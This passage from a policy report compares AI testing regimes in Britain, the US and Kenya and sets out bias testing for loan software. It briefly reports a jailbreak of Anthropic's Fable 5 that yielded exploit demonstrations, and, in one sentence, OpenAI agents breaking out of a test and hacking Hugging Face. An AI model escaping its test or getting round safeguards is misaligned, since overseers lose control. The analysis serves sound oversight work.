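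The policy of regulating at the point of use already has an exception. Narayan told the human rights committee that model developers would face separate criminal liability for their models' ability to create child sexual abuse material. Ministers were therefore willing to legislate for models themselves when the harm was serious enough. Help with a biological weapon seems to meet that standard too, although it is harder to define in criminal law.

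#### What compulsion would add

AISI's loss of access in September weakened Narayan's argument, because its skill had not changed. But a British law might not have helped much. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so a duty to submit models before releasing them in Britain would not have applied to it. The duty could have covered the models launched on 22 September, if the companies offered them in Britain. The companies would then have had to choose between British law and a request from their own government, and might well have delayed the British launch.

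An agreement between the two governments would deal with that problem more directly, though it would depend on the White House keeping to it. A University of Surrey paper recommends such agreements to guarantee access to AI in general, after US licensing rules briefly cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June.

A law would be more useful for the ordinary shortcomings that Maynard described. It could guarantee testers a minimum number of weeks, require developers to hand over the version they intend to release, including its safeguards, and cover developers that have never volunteered for testing. Parliament would have to decide what is to be tested, since eWEEK notes that a bare model and an agent with internet access, passwords and permission to run programs can pose different risks. The law would do little about a model that its developer has already made available for anyone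 to download.

#### What it might cost

The most likely drawback of requiring access by law is that companies would hand over only what the law listed. Some of the most useful help AISI gets, such as developers switching off filters or having an engineer explain an odd result, would be hard to write into a statute. Developers might also have lawyers review every answer if a finding could lead to a penalty.

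The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues for this reason that AISI should not become a regulator, a role that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. It proposes making AISI independent of government departments and passing a narrow, flexible bill on frontier safety. This is partly compatible with the Ada Lovelace proposal, because a new regulator could hold the powers while AISI continued testing. Separating the roles would only partly solve the problem, because developers would know that AISI's findings were going to the regulator.

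A reserve power to demand access looks like the better first step. The regulator would use it only if a developer refused access or left too little time for testing, so little would change for companies that already cooperate. The case for letting the regulator set release conditions is less settled, since the tests are still immature. But without that power, a developer could ignore the result of a compelled test, and ministers have not explained what they would do then.

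### An AI bill or an international agreement

The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the most powerful models but has not introduced a bill. Pressure grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 4 September, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter.

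In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. One is access to models. Britain also has no definition of acceptable risk, no duty on developers to report incidents, and no power to restrict or halt a deployment. The committee thought no single law would fill all the gaps and suggested combining targeted rules, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

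Burnham chose to start with the international part. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, calls for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Governments would agree on four principles:

- humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
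- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI's job is to publish details of new international standards for discussion. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's help to companies that want independent evaluation, which keeps testing voluntary. Six days later Jonathan Reynolds rejected mandatory testing, so the government now sounds less open to a law than Narayan did in July.

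Putting the international agreement first makes some sense because most frontier developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction, and an agreement that included the United States could secure access that a British statute cannot. But an agreement could take years and may be another set of voluntary promises. Britain could also pass a modest access law during the talks. The main argument for waiting is Reynolds's fear that a country acting alone would lose technology, which is more plausible for a ban on risky models than for a few weeks of testing.

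AISI's warning was more urgent than the government's timetable. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that De Zoete and the research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November that there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend.

Burnham also made AISI's expertise available to other countries that want to make frontier models safer. Kenya could ask for that help before it passes any law, perhaps to test a chatbot in Kiswahili. It would do better to talk to Britain's data protection and equality regulators about loan software.

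## Mandate, access and powers of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI can't make a developer submit a model for testing, and it can't stop a release. But the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, forced Anthropic to switch off two new models in June 2026, three days after their launch. The department used its export control powers, apparently without relying on anything CAISI had found.

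### Legal basis and mission

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and has no statute of its own. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would give it one and authorise its funding. The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the center harder to abolish but would not by itself require developers to cooperate. Congress was still deadlocked over AI at the end of September, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

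No statute defines the center's mission, so the commerce secretary can rewrite it. Howard Lutnick did this in June 2025, when he turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. NIST (2025) described the new body as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. CAISI stayed inside NIST and kept making voluntary agreements with developers. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called this a continuation of the institute's core mission.

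Apart from testing, some of CAISI's tasks have little to do with safety. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, they include ensuring American dominance of international AI standards and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If Kenya asked CAISI how to test American software, it would be taking advice from a body whose job includes resisting foreign rules on such software.

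On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). By late October CAISI's name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its main agreements with developers predate the change, and CAISI is still the more familiar name.

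The center's mission has changed little since 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluations of "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center also examines foreign systems for hidden backdoors. The list doesn't mention bias, so another body would have to deal with a biased loan-scoring tool, as in Britain.

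#### Who directs it

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. One lasted only days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

The commerce secretary can overrule the center, and the White House may now have more direct influence. Two former officials said CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear officials will soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. Both could happen, and an informal arrangement would make it hard for outsiders to tell who had changed a report.

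### What developers have agreed to

The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers.

The agreements let the government evaluate models before public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The three newer agreements also cover assessments after release and joint security research (Digital Watch, *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*). Testing after release can find tricks that the first testers missed.

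Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that testing under the May agreements can take place in classified environments. The public will therefore see fewer of the results. CAISI's mission is to lead unclassified evaluations, so other agencies presumably lead at least some of the classified work.

A developer can presumably withdraw from its agreement with CAISI, because the agreements are voluntary and those with OpenAI and Anthropic are memorandums of understanding, which usually aren't legally enforceable. CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model that its developer has released for download, and it has evaluated several such Chinese models.

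CAISI also has research partners that don't make frontier models. Under a 2025 agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests, the government chose chemistry as the first subject and Scale produced a set of questions, which it keeps private so that developers can't train their models on them. In *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026), Scale's head of policy says that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

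### The executive order of June 2026

An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 comes closest to establishing a general American system of pre-release review. It gave the main jobs to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, these agencies had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers.

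Under the framework, the government may get up to 30 days with a model before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns that the order would hurt American competitiveness, and that the final version shortened the period.

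The order doesn't make testing a condition of release, and it expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permit requirements (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) still describes it as the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation, with substantial new machinery for a process labelled voluntary. That seems right, because once agencies have a threshold, a secret test and a review period, a later president or Congress could make the review compulsory fairly easily.

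Ten days after disclaiming any power to license the distribution of models, the administration told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

### How the government took Fable 5 offline

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are built on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

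The main events, all in 2026, were:

- **9 June:** Anthropic released both models.
- **12 June:** The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic disabled both for everyone.
- **23 June:** A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order.
- **26 June:** Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June:** He withdrew the controls, after 18 days.
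- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned to users worldwide.

The order covered foreigners both in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so Americans lost access too. The Miami Herald reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience.

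#### The reason for the order

Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic thought this was minor. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was testing its own product, but others could repeat the tests fairly easily because many of the models were public.

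A senior administration official said that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If so, the dispute was partly about whether Anthropic had taken the government's concerns seriously, which a better test would not have settled.

#### The doubtful legal basis

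Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security, a legal affairs site, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Using one to restrict access to an AI model was new.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. The first is a regulation about military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. But the letter applied to foreigners from all countries and didn't specify the military-intelligence uses at issue. The second provision, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

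The essay's main question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner types a question and gets an answer. The user never receives the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Export officials have treated cloud computing as a service outside their rules, and have said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories copy American models by asking them huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. The essay responds that the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of ordinary software as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is persuasive, though a court might defer more to the government on national security. Because Commerce withdrew the controls a week after the lawsuit, a court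 may never decide the point.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and were not required to (S&P Global, 2026).

#### CAISI's part in it

CAISI's findings probably helped to end the order, though they don't seem to have prompted it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and others had attacked Fable's safeguards before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The company didn't name CAISI, but pre-release testing of this kind is CAISI's job.

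After the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the US lifted the export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*.

Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is awkward for the Commerce Department, because one part of it thought highly of safeguards whose weakness had apparently led another part to take the product away from its users.

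#### What the order can and can't do

In June 2026 the United States withdrew a popular product worldwide in one evening, which strongly suggests that it has a means of stopping a release.

The power has limits. It was used three days after Fable's launch, when people were already using the model. It restricts foreigners, so a developer that could check its customers' nationality might have kept serving Americans. It would also do little about a model that people have already downloaded. According to the essay, the export rules exempt widely disseminated software.

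The threat of an order may matter more than the order itself. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also said it would assign staff to help the testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government research. These promises are more detailed than most descriptions of CAISI's agreements. They are formally voluntary, but Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse because its main product had just been switched off. Johnson, reporting for CyberScoop, described the outcome as an agreement between the company and the department to release the models with new guardrails.

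### Other American powers over AI

CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. According to NIST, CAISI supports evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, a government AI platform. NIST's summary doesn't mention a pass mark, and a developer that fails the evaluation can still sell to customers outside the federal government.

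California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and Colorado has one on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado's law comes closest to the bias checks proposed for KAISI. xAI has sued to challenge it, and the Justice Department has intervened in the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A draft federal bill would temporarily override certain state AI laws. As long as the state laws survive, an applicant whom a lender's software treats unfairly is therefore more likely to get help from a state than from CAISI.

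The June order told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). This addresses misuse after a model is released.

**Presidential pressure.** American developers withheld models from AISI in September because the White House asked them to. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to assess them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn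 these steps into law.

The accord assigns checking to an auditor that the company works with, although the government already has its own testing center, CAISI. Duball found no announced means of enforcement, and by November the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor compliance. Trump has also created a "Super Intelligence Force" in the White House, so CAISI may have to compete for influence as well as money.

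### Is a standards body enough?

In May 2025, Lutnick argued for a body that serves industry. He said companies want "a place to go" where someone has checked a model, and that the government was "not going to regulate it". Developers do seem to want this, as five have signed agreements and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

CAISI has also outlasted the administration that created it, which a regulator that could impose fines might not have done. Its standards work can help people who never deal with it directly. For example, NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on CAISI's draft practices for measuring how much a model adds to what its user could already do, and testers in other countries could use those practices without permission.

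The objection is that nobody outside government can rely on checks they can't see. CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they choose. This overlooks the government's tests, but it's nearly true for a hospital or bank deciding whether to trust a model. CAISI's draft guidance doesn't fill that gap, since it explains how to test models but doesn't report how any particular model performed.

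Anthropic raised a second objection. While complying with the June order, the company said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The complaint is reasonable, although a frontier developer has an interest in rules that also bind its competitors. The Commerce Department has expert testers and has shown that it can take a model offline, but no published rule links the testers' findings to that power. Outsiders don't know what CAISI would have to find before the department acted, or whether the department would consult it first.

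Congress could fix this without making CAISI a regulator. It could leave the power to restrict a model with Commerce but require the department to get CAISI's written assessment first, give the developer a few days to respond, and publish its reasons. An emergency exception could cover an attack already under way. The Obernolte bill could include such a rule, although the administration would probably object to losing some of its freedom to act. Developers might object too, because a clear power to block releases would be easier to defend in court than the one the government used in June.

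## Deciding which systems to assess and what to ask for

An assessor must first decide whether a system falls within its remit. For the checks proposed for KAISI, a list of specific uses would probably work better than the list of sectors in Kenya's AI Bill or the computing thresholds that lawmakers apply to frontier models. But no selection method solves the problem that a Kenyan lender may be using a foreign company's model that it knows little about.

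The assessor first checks that the product counts as AI and that no exclusion applies. Kenya's draft policy excludes both personal, non-commercial use and research in controlled settings that does not affect the public, according to Khusoko. The Bill's definition of AI is so broad that it might cover even a simple points table that a lender's computer applies automatically. That seems right, since simple software can refuse a creditworthy applicant as easily as complicated software can.

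### Selecting by sector

The Bill has four risk tiers, which Parliament of Kenya's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) summarises:

- **Unacceptable risk:** systems that pose severe threats, which the Bill would ban.
- **High risk:** systems used in critical sectors, including healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration.
- **Limited risk:** systems with moderate risks.
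- **Minimal risk:** systems with negligible risks.

Only the high-risk tier gives assessors a definite test, a list of sectors. A sector list is quick to use, and a company can't easily avoid it by understating what its software does. But this list doesn't name transport, housing or entertainment, so it could miss a driverless bus, a tool that screens tenants, or a companion chatbot for teenagers. The word "including" leaves room to add those sectors.

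The main objection is that the list covers too many systems. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), an alert from the Nairobi law firm Oraro & Company Advocates, warns that a large bank's lending software and a small firm's bookkeeping tool might be treated the same because both are used in finance. Kenya has 7.4 million micro, small and medium-sized businesses, and few could afford a human rights study of their invoicing software.

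The reply is that the tiers are only an outline and regulations would supply detailed criteria and examples. The Bill also defines a high-risk system as one that "poses significant risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, or societal welfare". Regulations could use that definition to exclude bookkeeping systems.

The Bill's text, reproduced in a clause-by-clause review by Oraro & Company Advocates, says only that regulations "may" provide the criteria, so the minister could leave them out. In *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, a policy brief from Strathmore University, Onyango (2026) criticises the lack of a timeline for standards on measuring risk and proposes a 12-month deadline.

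The high-risk category could also turn out to be too narrow as well as too broad. Latif (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, worries that software refusing someone a mobile loan might not count as high-risk once the regulations appear. If lawyers can't tell whether bookkeeping or credit scoring counts as high-risk, companies won't be able to either. Oraro suggests putting clear criteria in the act itself, which looks sensible for whatever law follows the draft policy.

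### Selecting by use

The EU AI Act lists particular uses within eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The essential services uses include evaluating people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud, and the employment uses include filtering job applications. Bookkeeping isn't on the list. The Act covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as some medical devices, under a separate rule.

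A listed use can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm. The exemption covers systems that:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
- improve work that a person has already finished
- look for departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing human review
- do preparatory work for an assessment.

The Act exempts no system that profiles people, and profiling includes using personal data to evaluate their finances. A lender therefore cannot get an exemption by arguing that its software only prepares a summary for a loan officer.

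The weak point is that providers decide for themselves whether they are exempt, though they must document their reasoning. An unforeseen use also isn't covered until someone adds it to the list. The list can still be too broad, since it covers a lender with 50 customers just as it covers a national bank.

Kenya would need its own list. Agriculture is one of the Bill's sectors but not one of the EU's areas, and bad planting advice could cost a Kenyan smallholder a season's income.

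### Selecting by capability or computing power

Testers of frontier models have to choose which ones to assess before anyone knows all their uses. One way to choose is by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Providers of models above the EU threshold have extra duties, including adversarial testing and cybersecurity, as Latif explains.

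A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold, though the two models might behave similarly.

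By the same formula, fitting a simple credit-scoring model with 20 variables by going through 100,000 past loans 100 times takes about a billion operations. No plausible compute threshold would cover this model, no matter how many creditworthy applicants were refused because of it.

Compute is a convenient basis for choosing which systems to assess because developers can estimate it before training starts. But it measures the effort put into a model better than the danger the model poses. A compute threshold can miss a small model built for a dangerous specialty, and it will catch more unremarkable models as large training runs become common.

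A capability threshold, like the one for hacking in the American order of June 2026, is more direct than a compute threshold, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether it crosses the threshold. An institute could limit the work by using compute to pick models for a quick test, and the results would then determine which ones get full testing. KAISI has little need for a threshold of its own unless Kenyan developers start training models on this scale, but it could use one to decide which foreign test reports to collect.

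### A Nairobi lender using a foreign model

Suppose a lender in Nairobi sends each applicant's mobile-money history over the internet to a general-purpose model run by an American company. The model returns a score out of 100, and the lender refuses anyone below 60. The three methods would select different things:

| Method | Scoring system | Model behind it | Lender's bookkeeping tool |
|---|---|---|---|
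| By sector (Kenyan Bill) | In, unless regulations exclude it | Not covered separately | Possibly in |
| By use (EU list) | In | Separate rules for general-purpose models | Out |
| By compute or capability | Out | In, if above the threshold | Out |

The use list gives the most sensible result for the lender's own software. The list would be a useful addition to Kenyan law because, according to Latif, the Central Bank's 2022 rules for digital lenders acknowledge algorithmic lending but don't regulate how the algorithms decide.

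#### Who must supply what

Latif argues that under the Bill, the lender would have a deployer's duties and the model's maker would have none. The lender might also count as a provider, because the definition includes anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. It would then have to give the Commissioner an annual compliance report.

The lender can hand over the instructions it gives the model, the applicants' data, the scores, the cut-off, its decisions and its repayment records. The Bill's text doesn't limit the Commissioner's demands for information to providers, although Parliament's digest does, so the lender would probably have to comply even though it only deploys the model.

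The lender can't supply the model's training data, the maker's internal test results, or a reliable account of how the model arrives at a score. It may not know that the maker has updated the model. Yet the Bill would require providers and deployers to keep records of training datasets for at least five years, which this lender can't do if the requirement is taken literally.

The lender could ask the maker for help, though a small customer has little bargaining power. EU law requires makers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data, and an assessor in Nairobi can read those summaries. The assessor can also submit invented applications to the lender's system and study the scores without the maker's cooperation.

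If that isn't enough, the lender could switch to a simpler score built on its own loan records. This might predict defaults about as well, and the lender could explain it.

### Foreign companies and foreign assessments

The draft policy is also meant to apply to the model's maker. It covers foreign providers whose systems people in Kenya use or rely on, or whose outputs have "direct and foreseeable effects" there. Issaias and Khaoma point out that it doesn't clearly limit this to companies that meant to serve the Kenyan market. An American developer could therefore be covered because one Kenyan lender had signed up on its website.

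The Bill is narrower. Latif thinks its definitions assume some presence in Kenya, and Onyango recommends extending it to foreign systems that affect people there. Latif's precedent is Kenya's digital service tax, which applied to foreign companies' revenue from Kenyan users. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also imposes obligations on foreign operators whose services Koreans use.

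Enforcement would be harder than the tax comparison suggests. A developer may pay a modest tax to keep its Kenyan customers but refuse to hand over details of its training data, because keeping those details secret could be worth more to it than the whole Kenyan market. Latif concedes that Kenya lacks the EU's market power.

A more practical rule would bar lenders from using a model for high-risk decisions unless its maker supplied certain basic documents. Kenya could enforce this against the lenders, though they might lose access to some good models.

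#### When to accept someone else's assessment

The draft policy would let Kenya recognise compliance with foreign rules that are substantially equivalent, if the minister finds them adequate. The criteria for this don't exist yet, but they should distinguish findings about a model from findings about its use. If a foreign tester shows that a model leaks confidential data, Kenya has little reason to repeat the test. But a finding that loan software treats German applicants fairly is weak evidence that it will treat applicants in Kisumu fairly.

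The minister should also consider who assessed the system. For credit scoring, the EU AI Act lets providers assess their own systems, so recognising EU compliance could mean accepting a company's own assessment. Parts of the EU system are also unfinished. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026) reports that Ireland published its bill to give the Act full effect only on 19 June 2026.

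Voluntary tests by AISI or CAISI may be thorough, but they aren't rules that a company complies with, so Kenya might need a separate way to accept them.

### Systems already in use

Retrospective risk assessments would be due within two years for systems already running when the policy takes effect, or three years if they are high-risk, Khusoko reports. If the policy took effect on 1 January 2027, a lender already scoring applicants with a high-risk system would have until the start of 2030.

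Giving the riskiest systems the most time seems backwards, although high-risk assessments take more work and Kenya has few people to do them. In the meantime, the lender would keep refusing people, and other companies would have an incentive to launch before the deadline.

A better compromise would be to require a short file on every high-risk system within a few months and leave the full assessment for later. KAISI could then start with the systems that affect the most people.

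### Changes that should trigger a new assessment

The grace period also depends on what counts as the same system. If the lender replaces its model in 2028, there seems to be little reason for it to keep the extra time. The Bill doesn't settle this, because it requires an assessment before deployment but doesn't specify any later change that would require another.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must reassess a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the original assessment didn't plan for and that affects compliance with the Act, or a change in the system's intended purpose. For the Nairobi lender, sensible triggers would be:

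- a new model or model version
- a new cut-off
- a new kind of data, such as applicants' phone contacts
- a new group of customers or type of loan
- less human review of refusals
- a serious incident, or an unexplained jump in refusals.

Repeating the full assessment after every change to a system would be wasteful. A lender that moves its cut-off for approving loans, for example, could recalculate refusal rates for each group without repeating its security tests.

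Changes by the model's maker are the hardest to catch. If the maker offers versions that don't change, the lender should use one and ask for notice before it is withdrawn. The lender could also rerun the same 500 old applications every month and tell the assessor if more than, say, ten decisions changed. The right threshold depends on how much the model's answers vary when nothing has changed, so the lender should measure that first.

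### The file to request

An assessor should request a file before starting any tests. For the Nairobi lender it would contain:

| Item | From the lender | From the model's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision the score affects, the cut-off, and uses the lender rules out | Uses the maker permits and forbids |
| Affected groups | Number of applicants, where they live, their languages, and who might lose out | Groups and languages the maker knows the model handles badly |
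| Data | Every kind of data used, its source, and where the lender sends it | A summary of the training data, and what the maker does with applicants' data |
| Model version | Exact version, settings and instructions, with the date of the last change | Record of changes, and notice of future ones |
| Earlier test results | Results on Kenyan applicants, including failures | Security and capability tests, with the version tested |
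| Human oversight | Who can overturn a refusal, how long they spend on each case, and how often they do it | Known weaknesses that reviewers should look for |
| Incident plan | Who can switch the system off, how the lender would then process applications, and whom it would notify | A contact for urgent problems, and a promise to report faults |

Latif reports that Kenyan digital lenders' scoring systems use social network data and device metadata as well as transaction histories, so "customer data" isn't a sufficient answer in the data row.

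The lender should mark any information it can't get as missing, and record who holds it and when the lender asked for it. The assessor can then decide whether to test the model without it, ask the maker for it directly, or advise against using the model for loans. A small business with a low-risk tool should need to provide only a page covering the tool's purpose, data and supplier.

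## Testing a system for bias

A bias test compares how a system treats different groups of people. Two competent assessors can study the same loan decisions and disagree about whether they are fair, because sensible measures of fairness conflict. The measure closest to the harm is the hardest to get, because a lender usually doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The assessor names the groups and the harm, obtains data, chooses measures, and runs the test. If the test finds a gap, the assessor looks for the causes and tests again after the lender has tried to fix it.

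### The groups, the harm and the data

An assessor testing for bias needs a more specific question than "Is this software biased?", such as whether lending software refuses creditworthy rural applicants more often than creditworthy urban ones.

The groups worth comparing depend on the country. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (Oketch, Lalor and Abbasi, 2025) compared ethnic groups instead of races because over 95% of its Kenyan survey respondents were Black. An assessor testing a Kenyan lender's system might also compare men with women, young applicants with old, and rural applicants with urban, as well as combinations such as older rural women.

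A lending system can harm the people it approves as well as those it refuses. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) reports on nine months of fieldwork among Nairobi's credit-scoring firms. One startup adjusts the loan size for each borrower, so a test that only compared approvals would miss any tendency to offer rural borrowers less. Lending to people who can't repay also hurts them. By 2020, Kenya's credit bureaus had negative listings for over 2.6 million people, about 15% of whom owed less than $2.

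The assessor needs the lender's data on applicants, its scores, decisions and repayment records, and the group each applicant belongs to. KAISI would need lenders' own records because public data won't be enough. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, know of no public African dataset on loan defaults that matches the coverage of gender, education and location in the household surveys they used.

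Those records need checking. Most lenders identify borrowers by phone number, but phone companies resell inactive numbers, and an engineer told Mwesigwa and colleagues that some numbers had belonged to six or seven people. An applicant could be refused because of a previous owner's debts. The records also leave out people who never applied, some of whom may not have had a suitable phone.

### Three measures applied to one lender

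An assessor of loan software has at least three measures to consider:

- **Selection rate:** the share of applicants the system approves.
- **False rejection rate:** among people who would have repaid, the share the system refuses.
- **Calibration:** whether a score means the same thing in each group. If the system gives 100 rural applicants an 80% chance of repaying, about 80 of them should repay, and the same should hold for urban applicants. The repayment rate among approved borrowers is a rough check on this, because it lumps together everyone above the cut-off.

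Suppose an assessor tests a lender's model on 1,000 urban and 1,000 rural borrowers and knows which ones would repay, 800 in the urban group and 700 in the rural group. These figures are invented but realistic, since a product lead at a Kenyan bank told Mwesigwa and colleagues to expect 20% to 30% of new mass-market borrowers to default.

The model approves 720 of the good urban borrowers and 560 of the good rural borrowers. It also approves 60 defaulters from each group.

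| Measure | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 780 of 1,000 (78%) | 620 of 1,000 (62%) |
| False rejection rate | 80 of 800 (10%) | 140 of 700 (20%) |
| Repayment among the approved | 720 of 780 (92.3%) | 560 of 620 (90.3%) |

The rural selection rate is 0.795 times the urban one. This narrowly fails the "four-fifths rule", a convention from 1978 American hiring guidelines that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Kanziga and colleagues report the threshold for reference but don't base any decision on it, because critics have raised serious objections to it. Four more rural approvals would have brought the ratio to exactly 0.8 and changed almost nothing for rural applicants as a group.

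The false rejection rates look much worse for the lender, since rural applicants who would repay are twice as likely to be refused as urban applicants who would. But the lender can point out that its approved rural borrowers repay slightly less often than its approved urban borrowers, so it doesn't seem to be holding rural applicants to a higher standard. All of these calculations are correct.

Overall accuracy does not help in testing for bias because it combines the results for different groups. The model is correct for 83% of the 2,000 borrowers, but for 86% of urban borrowers and 80% of rural ones.

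For loans, the false rejection rate should probably carry the most weight, because it measures how often the lender wrongly turns people away. The selection rate is a useful first screen because it needs no repayment data. Assessors should write down which measures they will use, and how large a gap would matter, before seeing any results. Otherwise they can too easily pick the measure that gives a convenient answer.

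### Why the measures can't all be equal

The conflict follows from counting the approved good borrowers in two ways:

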